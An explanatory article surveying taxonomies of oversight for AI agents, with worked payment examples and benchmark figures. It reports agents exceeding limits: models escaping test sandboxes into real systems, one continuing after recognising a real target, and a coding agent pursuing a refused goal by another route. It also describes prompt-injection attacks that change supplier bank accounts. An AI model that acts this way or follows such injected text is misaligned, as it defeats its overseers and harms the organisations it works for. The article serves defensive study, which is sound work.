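# Taxonomies of oversight and control for agentic AI systems

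## AI agents and the means of supervising them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through tools. A chatbot asked about an unpaid bill produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent asked the same question may find the bill in a mailbox, compare it with the order and pay it. The people who hand over such work are still responsible for the result, so they limit what the agent can reach, approve some of its actions, watch what it does, and stop it or undo its work when something goes wrong. Researchers, companies and governments have classified these means of supervision in many ways, often placing the same one in different categories.

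There is no settled definition of an agent. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview by the French data protection authority, points to a single OECD report that lists about ten. The related term "agentic AI" adds to the confusion because its meaning also varies. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and finds a persistent gap in how they define agentic AI. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* generally reserves the term for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task, whereas IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also applies it to a system with one agent.

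Still, the definitions have much in common. According to IMDA, agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, toward a goal that a user has set. Existing law can also cover agents without defining them. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them.

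### How an agent works

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can read the company's mail, edit supplier records, make payments and write to suppliers. It makes 400 payments in an eight-hour day, and without supervision 2 of them would have an error, such as the wrong amount or account.

The central part of an AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that interprets inputs and chooses the next step. Instructions define the model's role and limits, such as a rule to pay only invoices that match an order. Memory stores information for later use, such as a note that a supplier has changed its bank. Tools connect the model to other systems, such as a mailbox, a supplier database and a payment system.

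The model in an AI agent produces only text. The agent makes a payment, for example, when the software around the model reads some of that text as a command and carries it out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this software the harness and distinguishes it from both the model and the environment in which the actions take effect. Changing the harness can alter what an agent achieves even if the model stays the same, so a company that tests only the model learns rather little about the agent it will run. The company can also use the harness to limit spending or request approval.

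An agent works in a cycle. The model chooses a step, the harness carries it out with a tool, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. For example, if an invoice arrives with an account number that differs from the one on file, the agent might ask the supplier about it, or it might update the record and pay. No programmer specified that choice in advance, and the company may not learn what the agent did unless someone checks.

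### Action space, autonomy and who is responsible

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the set of actions the agent is able and permitted to take, which depends on its tools and the permissions attached to them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved.

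IMDA illustrates action space and autonomy with two versions of a software engineering agent. The first can search and read any file to diagnose a fault without asking, but it cannot change anything or reach outside systems, so it has a small action space and a fair amount of autonomy. The second can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, so it has a larger action space and less autonomy. The company with the invoice agent can also adjust the two separately. It can shrink the action space by removing the tool for editing supplier records, and the agent will decide about everything else as freely as before. If it instead has a clerk confirm each payment, the agent can still do all the same things, but with less autonomy. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a failure would be, and autonomy affects how likely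 one is.

Neither property follows from how capable the model is. A strong model may have no authority to act, as Zhu and Cai point out, and a weak one may hold broad credentials. They therefore distrust the single scales of autonomy levels that other researchers use to rank agents.

Responsibility for an agent usually falls on more than one organisation. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. If the company buys its invoice agent from a software vendor, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. If the company builds the agent itself and runs it under its own name, it is both, because "putting into service" includes supply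 for one's own use.

The developer of the underlying model is often another party. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that model developers generally have the most technical expertise, while system providers and deployers know the setting better. A model developer cannot fully anticipate some risks because they arise only once the model runs inside a particular agent with particular tools. For instance, it has no way of knowing how the invoice company checks a change of bank details.

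### Why agents are harder to supervise

When a system gives a single answer, such as a credit score or a draft letter, a person can inspect it before anyone relies on it. The answer may be hard to explain, but people can at least see it, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes. To understand an agent, however, they need the whole trajectory of its actions, including why it called in another agent or changed course after a failure.

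Supervisors of an agent can have a long trajectory to review. The invoice agent makes 400 payments in eight hours. If each payment takes five actions (open the mail, read the invoice, look up the supplier, pay, send a confirmation), the agent takes 2,000 actions a day, or one every 14.4 seconds. A person who checked every action would work full time, find one wrong payment in every 200, and do much of the work that the company bought the agent to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. IMDA adds that this speed makes it hard to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

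Small errors also add up. Suppose each of the five actions has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, and any error makes the payment wrong. The chance of a wrong payment is then 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, which is 2 payments in 400. Most spot checks would miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 actions. In practice, one error can also cause others. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists compounding error and drift from the intended goal among the features that distinguish agents, and IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads later steps to order far too much or too little. Similarly, one wrong account number in a supplier record would misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

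Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. In IMDA's example, an agent that books a meeting at the wrong hour can rebook it, but it cannot take back an email sent to an outside party. Similarly, the company can quickly restore a supplier record that the invoice agent has edited, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster's account. Checking the results at the end of the day is too late for irreversible actions. According to Mitchell and colleagues, testing beforehand is not enough either, because developers build agents for flexible use and cannot list every sequence of actions in advance. They conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it is running.

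An agent may also delegate work to other agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may create sub-agents or follow long chains of delegation that their operators do not always see. In one of its scenarios, several agents approve payments together and an error goes unnoticed. Each agent made part of the decision, so it is hard to tell which one caused the mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that even where each agent's log is readable, no single log contains the full chain of reasoning.

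Some harm shows only across a series of actions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock reasonably well, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. No single output was erroneous, since shops ordinarily give discounts. The invoice agent could fail in a similar way. On Monday it reads a message, apparently from a supplier, with a new account number, and edits the record. On Thursday it pays a genuine invoice, for the right amount, to the account on file, and a clerk who saw only that payment would have no reason to object.

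How hard it is to supervise an agent depends a good deal on the setting. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent, whose work has to pass tests and leaves a line-by-line record of changes, may be easier to verify than a stronger model that operates someone's account by clicking through its interface.

### Four kinds of measure

"Measure" here means anything people use to supervise an agent, whatever a particular scheme calls it. The meanings of "oversight" and "control" are disputed, so those words appear below only in the sense used in a named scheme. IMDA's framework illustrates the difficulty, since it lists human approval among an agent's "controls" and later treats it under "meaningful human oversight".

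Permissions apply before an agent acts. They are software-enforced limits on what the agent may access or do, such as a maximum payment amount.

Approval also comes before an action, but it is given case by case. At an approval gate, the agent cannot make the payment until a person, or a system standing in for one, approves it.

A person or program monitors an agent by checking its actions, messages or reasoning for problems, either live or afterward from records.

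Shutdown and rollback are for cases where something has gone wrong or seems about to. Shutdown stops the agent, possibly in the middle of a task, and rollback restores the affected systems to their state before the agent acted.

### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy, or classification with defined categories, has at least three practical uses in supervising agents. A law or contract can assign duties by category. For example, it can require the vendor of an invoice-processing agent to supply a working shutdown, and the company using the agent to provide staff to approve its actions. A company that sorts its own oversight measures into the categories may find a gap, such as having four forms of monitoring but no way to recover a payment. A buyer can compare two products whose sellers both promise a "human in the loop", a phrase that different schemes define differently.

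A useful taxonomy needs a stated dividing principle. *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work* (2023) uses a "meta characteristic", a definition that an item must meet to be included in the classification. Without such a principle, a list may put "monitoring" (an activity) next to "the finance team" (the people who do it) and "after payment" (a time), so that a single evening check of the accounts belongs under all three.

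The categories should also not overlap, and together they should cover the field. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) takes both requirements from a widely used method by Nickerson and colleagues and applies them within each dimension of a taxonomy. The evening check can therefore be "after the action" on a dimension of timing and "by a person" on a dimension of who performs it without any overlap. Categories do overlap when a control fits more than one of them on the same dimension. For example, IMDA's "guardrails" monitor and constrain an agent before, during or after it acts, so they do not fit into a single timing category.

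The four kinds above can also be hard to tell apart. A rule that sends payments over a certain sum to the finance manager resembles a permission, but it is an approval gate because a person decides each case. A program that detects an odd payment and freezes the agent is best counted as two measures, one that monitors and one that stops.

The remaining test is agreement between users: two people who classify the same item separately should put it in the same place. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) lists this among its quality criteria as reliability, and *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024) has a similar criterion, replicability. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

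κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both people use each of two categories half the time, pₑ is 0.5. Agreement on 70 of 100 items then gives a kappa of only 0.4, while complete agreement gives 1.

Real taxonomies can do poorly on this test. Three researchers who each applied the first version of *SoK* (2026), a classification of the factors that influence how organisations respond to cyber attacks, reached a kappa of 0.39. After the team rewrote the category names, descriptions and factors, a later round reached 0.527. With two equally common categories, that would mean agreement on about 76 items in 100. The researchers were developing the scheme themselves and discussed their disagreements as they went, so a vendor and a regulator reading a category for the first time would probably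 agree less often.

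## Permissions and other limits set in advance

Permissions work even when nobody is watching the agent, because software between the model and its tools checks each action the agent attempts against limits set in advance. These limits range from withholding a tool entirely to capping payments to one supplier.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent has read an invoice for 900 euros. Its model calls the payment tool with the supplier, account, amount and invoice number. Before any money moves, the permission system must identify the agent making the call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise developers to give each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys, and to reject any agent not listed in a trusted registry. If several agents share a key that never changes, an attacker who steals it can impersonate any of them.

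*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of five accounts-payable agents built on seL4, a small operating system kernel with machine-checked security proofs for certain configurations. When an agent calls a tool, the kernel attaches the agent's ID number to the call, and the agent cannot change it. If an attacker takes over the payment agent and has it pose as the approval agent, the bank tool still identifies the payment agent as the caller.

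The system also needs a record of whose authority the agent is using. If the accounts department may pay up to 5,000 euros without the finance manager's signature, an agent acting for the department should have the same limit. Singapore's framework suggests linking an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and recording whether the agent acts independently or for a particular user, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. The agent's permissions may follow from its role, or an authorised person may assign them. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the framework's May 2026 revision added guidance on managing agent identities.

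The policy check then compares the tool and its arguments with a list of rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this without a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule.

After the check, the system allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. A refusal need not end the task. By default, Progent gives the agent the reason and tells it to try other tools or arguments, though a developer can have it stop the agent instead.

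Last, the system records the call and the decision. The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to the logs, since a hijacked agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

### A policy for the invoice agent

The policy below would cover the invoice agent's ordinary work. The system goes down the list and applies the first decision it reaches.

```
for each tool call from the invoice agent, acting for the accounts department:

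    if tool is read_mail and mailbox is "invoices":    allow
    if tool is read_supplier:                          allow
    if tool is send_mail and recipient is on file:     allow

    if tool is edit_supplier:
        if field is "bank account":                    refer to finance manager
        else:                                          allow

    if tool is pay:
        if account is not the one on file:             refuse
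        if invoice matches no unpaid order:            refuse
        if total paid today + amount > 250,000:        refuse
        if amount > 5,000:                             refer to finance manager
        else:                                          allow

    anything else:                                     refuse

    in every case, record the agent, the call and the decision
```

The lines that refer a call to the finance manager are approval gates. One of them would catch the fraud described earlier, in which the agent changes a supplier's account number days before it pays a genuine invoice.

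Without a daily cap, the cap on single payments would limit very little, because an attacker who got past the other rules could make many payments of 5,000 euros. If payments average 500 euros, 400 of them come to 200,000 euros, so a daily cap of 250,000 leaves some room for a busy day while limiting the attacker to 50 payments of 5,000. At the agent's usual pace of one payment every 72 seconds, those 50 payments take an hour, so the daily cap limits the loss but leaves little time to notice the attack.

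The company could put the same rules in the agent's instructions instead, and the model would probably follow them most of the time. But the model has to interpret instructions like any other text, and this agent constantly reads text from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or document, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. When Alhindi tested agents under such attacks, the models attempted 2,095 calls to functions outside their permissions, and the kernel blocked them all. Instructions are still useful for rules that software cannot readily check, such as "query anything that looks odd".

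### Narrowing the action space

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The rule is hard to follow in practice because an agent's tasks vary and its developers tend to grant enough access for all of them.

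IMDA classifies an agent's tools first by which systems they can reach. Some work only in a sandbox, an environment isolated from all other systems, while others reach the organisation's own systems or outside services. Within each system, an agent may have read access to retrieve data or write access to change it. A computer-use agent, which operates a browser and desktop as a person would, is hard to restrict this way because its one tool gives it access to nearly everything.

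Read access is risky if the agent can also send data out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still cause the agent to leak confidential data in a plausible message. Splitting a tool into separate functions can help. In Alhindi's four-function bank tool, one agent can approve payments and another can make them, so neither can pay anyone alone.

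A system can check permissions once, at start-up, or again at each call. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent has broad access from the start and keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent uses account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. Alhindi's system also fixes its permissions before start-up, but the kernel checks every call against them. The trouble comes more from reusing an old decision than from the age of the rules. Fixed rules also let a reviewer read everything the agents will be able to do before they run, but they do not suit systems whose agents create new agents as they work.

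### How limits fail

The agencies' procurement scenario combines several common failures. An organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and communicate with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all its privileges, including the power to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted identity, which delays detection.

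Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. A trusted program acts on behalf of someone with less authority. In the procurement case, the agent's identity is genuine and its permissions cover the payments, but nobody checks whether the requester could have approved them directly. The agencies also describe an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT team asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Checking the requester's authority would have prevented this, as would narrower permissions, since installing a patch does not require deleting logs.

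Permissions also go out of date. A company may give the invoice agent access to last year's contracts for an audit and forget to remove it. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete. They also recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that any authority one agent passes to another have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

Even if agents don't pass on any permissions, an attacker can influence them through the text they pass to each other. Alhindi checked the accounts-payable team against Meta's Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that no agent should combine exposure to text from strangers, access to private data, and the ability to change things or send them out. Assessed separately, each of the five agents complied with the rule. Alhindi then traced where text could travel and found that four of them violated it, because text from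 a stranger's email could reach agents that saw private records and could act.

Alhindi then tried an attack in which an email from a supplier's usual address contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the agent changed the account in 7 of those. No money went to the attacker, but only because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. The next payment would have gone to the new account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that uses no model and extracts four fields from each invoice. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent. This works only where a few fixed fields are enough. It would not work for an agent that summarises customers' complaints, because that agent has to read what the customers wrote.

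### Measured results

Most tests of programmable permissions use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. It hides an attacker's instruction in the data that an agent's tools return, then scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

Writing a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a language model draft one from the user's request and propose updates as the agent learns more. This creates a risk, because the text that prompts an update may come from an attacker. Progent therefore compares the calls that the old and new policies allow. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

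A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, when it allows nothing that the old policy did not. For the invoice agent, lowering the payment cap from 5,000 to 2,000 euros would pass, but adding a payee would need approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison, so an attacker who fools the language model still cannot widen the policy unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as the model. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed such a review. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent's restrictions lowered task completion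 slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3%, when there was no attack. Under attack, completion rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because an agent whose harmful call fails can return to the user's task.

Progent guarantees that its policy cannot grow without approval, but the initial policy may be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's security depends heavily on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

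CaMeL, another design from 2025, restricts where data may go. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model plans the task from the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted data. An interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and applies the policy before every tool call. It could refuse a payment because the account number came from an email, even if the payment tool and the amount were acceptable. The same paper reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Shi and colleagues, however, write that it reduces usefulness and requires changes to the agent's internal architecture, whereas Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools.

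Alhindi's 2026 AgentDojo test used only the simplest kind of restriction, a list of permitted functions with no rules about their arguments. On 249 banking and messaging cases, each run three times with the small model GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function and 7% when it could call only those its task needed. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58% under the restriction. Alhindi reports that this drop was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily miss a real loss. The permissions came from AgentDojo's reference solutions, and a company that has to grant access before it knows the task would probably grant more.

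A model can also draw up the list of permitted tools. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed published AgentDojo runs in which a model chose the relevant tools from the task description before the agent started. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks, about the same as the 67.1% it completed without a defence. Shi and colleagues found that this kind of filter reduced task completion more than Progent did, because it must permit or remove a whole tool. Still, a plain list of tools seems to provide much of the protection, and rules about arguments stop some of the remaining attacks.

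Two policies can be about equally secure but differ greatly in how many tasks they let an agent complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo. The first refused consequential actions once the agent had encountered untrusted content, while the second could still allow them if their arguments met its conditions. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time under the first and 0.9% under the second, but the agent completed 33.2% of its tasks under the first and 62.5% under the second. The first policy would block every payment by the invoice agent, which reads an outsider's email before each one.

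Success rates also depend on what a benchmark counts. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In the banking tasks, where attacks had succeeded more than 40% of the time, none of the attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful involved a harmful call that ran. However, attackers diverted payments to the user's other existing payees, and the benchmark's score did not count these diversions. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests limits on delegated authority, assumed a worse case in which the attacker's call always follows the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model were fully compromised. Across 609 cases, 18 attacks still succeeded.

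Most of these tests used older models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that a standard AgentDojo attack on banking tasks never succeeded against two models from 2026, even without a defence. A list of known payees therefore prevented no successful attacks, and it reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. The sample was small, with 20 cases per condition, and Alhindi notes that attackers who adapt their methods still get past defences inside the model. Even so, the gains measured in 2025 probably overstate what the same permissions would add to a current model facing the same attacks.

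### Agents that left their test environments

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped or acted outside the environments meant to contain them during cybersecurity tests. The model's task in these tests is to break into simulated systems, often with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

In the most serious case, models broke out of sandboxes that were meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models could reach an internal service for installing software, which was connected to the internet. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get out, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also used the service to exchange messages, although the tests were supposed to keep them apart. OpenAI has since added network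 barriers designed to prevent one compromised service from opening a path to the internet.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and entered real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The false statement made this worse because it led Claude to take the real systems for part of the exercise. One model recognised that its target was real but carried on, while a newer one stopped. Blocking the connection at the network level would have prevented the access whichever model was running.

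OpenAI (2026) reported that the same testing company had made a similar mistake with OpenAI's models. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but the access was much broader than the task required. The institute told the agents which simulated networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. Some agents from OpenAI and another laboratory used real outside accounts and services without authorisation. The institute counted 19 such events, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

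### Harmful actions that the rules allow

If a policy blocks every action it does not explicitly allow, its designers do not have to list every dangerous action. For example, an agent without a tool for deleting files cannot delete them through its tools, even if no one anticipated that danger. However, attackers can still misuse the actions that the policy allows. Every successful attack on Alhindi's restricted agents used only functions that the user's task required, and about half used the payment function to send money to the attacker.

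More rules can reduce this problem, but a rule can only check information available to the software. It can compare an account number with the one on file, but it can't establish whether that number is still the supplier's or whether the person writing from the supplier's address works there. It is also hard to write rules for choosing between acceptable options. Shi and colleagues treat attacks that persuade an agent to favour one seller's product over others as outside Progent's scope, because the agent's permissions would allow it to buy any of them.

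Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents whose individual steps looked acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Nobody can review every possible sequence in advance, because an agent with five tools can make 3,125 (5⁵) different sequences of five calls, even before counting the different amounts, names and messages each call can contain.

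Sometimes an agent does its task in a harmful way without any attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A limit in the booking system could have stopped the agent, but the system's owners would have had to foresee that a customer's software might try this.

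The invoice policy above also has a gap. It refers bank account changes to the finance manager but lets the agent edit every other field in a supplier's record, including the email address. An attacker could have the agent change the email address to one the attacker controls, then request a change of bank account. The manager would receive the request and might well email the supplier at the new address to confirm it.

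## Human approval before an action

The invoice policy sends any payment over 5,000 euros or change of bank account to the finance manager, who can use knowledge that isn't in any rule, such as how a supplier's owner normally writes. But a manager who trusts a planted email address will still approve the fraud. An approval gate helps only if harmful actions reach it and the reviewer has the information, time and attention to recognise them.

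### From trigger to reply

A large possible loss can trigger a gate, hence the 5,000-euro threshold. Irreversibility can too, since a 900-euro transfer to a new foreign account may deserve a closer look than a 20,000-euro ledger entry that a clerk can reverse the next morning. Unusual behaviour is another possible trigger, such as an invoice three times a supplier's normal amount or forty edits to supplier records in an hour. Singapore's framework lists similar triggers, along with limits that users set for themselves.

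People who set their own rules in advance blocked the fewest excessive actions in one experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People who judged every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, and people who saw only the actions a model referred to them blocked 54%. A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked 40%, but the difference from the second group was not statistically reliable.

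The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Fatigue probably explains little of this, since nobody saw more than 18 prompts. Some of the excessive actions looked helpful. For example, 88% of the people who judged every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

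How well approval works also depends on what the reviewer sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

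Hossain and colleagues showed such requests to 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
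| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, which also roughly doubled the time they took. The further gain from linking the facts may be due to chance. To review a change of bank account, the finance manager would need to see the old and new account numbers, the message that prompted the change, and any other recent edits to the record, which would reveal the planted email address.

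The reviewer can then approve, refuse or edit the action. An edit might reduce the payment, or make the agent wait while the manager phones the supplier on the number in last year's contract. Approval should cover only the exact action under review, so the design by Hossain and colleagues checks again if the details change after approval.

It can be unclear how much a refusal rules out. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a software practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent stopped asking but carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

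If nobody answers a request for approval, a true gate makes the action wait. This is safe but can make a payment late, so a company needs a deputy to approve payments on the manager's days off. If the payment goes ahead unless someone objects, the company has a veto window, which some classifications put in a different category. Software that runs unattended can also stop when it needs approval. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ends the process if it is running without a user interface and would have to ask a person, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

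### Approving a plan or each action

An agent can also present a plan before it starts, so that the reviewer makes one decision about the whole task. People seem to engage more with plans than with requests to take a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of such requests. This does not prove that they review plans better, because a plan contains more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

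A plan reviewer can stop a bad approach before the agent starts work on it. But the agent writes the plan before it has seen most of the material. A plan to "pay all invoices that match an order" cannot account for a new account number in an email the agent has not yet opened. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, which is risky if the agent can change course.

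Approving each action avoids that problem but splits the work into pieces that may look harmless separately, like the file for the auditor. A checkpoint partway through a task is a compromise. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred such checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end, but this doesn't show that they caught more errors. The invoice company could have the manager approve each day's payments together, which makes odd ones easier to spot, and still require separate approval for every change of bank account.

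### How many errors get through

A simple formula shows how the choice of cases and the reviewer's attention combine:

wrong payments let through per day = B(1 − g·d)

If an agent proposes B wrong payments a day, a share g of them reach the approval gate, and the reviewer catches a share d of those, then B × (1 − g × d) wrong payments go through each day. With B = 2, g = 0.5 and d = 0.8, that is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. If fatigue cuts d to 0.3, the number rises to 1.7, so the gate stops only about one wrong payment every three days.

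The company might respond by sending every payment to the gate. At two minutes each, 400 payments take 13.3 hours, more than one clerk can do in a day. With g = 1 and d still at 0.8, only 0.4 wrong payments a day would get through, but a clerk who rushes through hundreds of similar invoices is unlikely to stay that alert. If d falls to 0.3, 1.4 wrong payments a day get through, more than the 1.2 that got through when a careful clerk saw only half of the errors. Reviewing every payment is better than using the smaller gate only if the clerk still catches more than 40% of the errors.

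Good triggers greatly reduce the review workload. Reviewing a random half of the company's payments gives a g of 0.5 and takes 6.7 hours. Triggers that select 40 payments, including half of the wrong ones, give the same g with 80 minutes of review.

The formula leaves out correct payments that the reviewer refuses. It also counts a 50-euro error the same as a 50,000-euro one, which the company can address by measuring B in euros.

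### What reviewers do in practice

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows repeated requests for approval. High approval rates are the evidence people cite most often for it, but on their own they don't show whether users are paying attention. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and an earlier account by the company gave 93%. A reviewer who made no mistakes would also approve 97% if 97 in 100 prompts concerned harmless commands. To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous.

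Anthropic commissioned a study that tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study, then replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline compares different people. Fatigue is the likely explanation for the decline, but it is only part of the problem, since most testers missed the command even early in a session.

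The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated system. Still, 13.6% is far below the 0.8 in the example above. If the finance manager caught only that share of the wrong payments that reached the gate, with g still at 0.5, nearly 1.9 of the 2 wrong payments would go through each day.

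Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

Experience also changes how people supervise agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

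Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the text of the study as reprinted in The Greek Courier, also suggests that some users may just have taken a while to change the default setting, which at the time made Claude Code ask about every action. People who dislike delegating may also give up on the tool before their 750th session.

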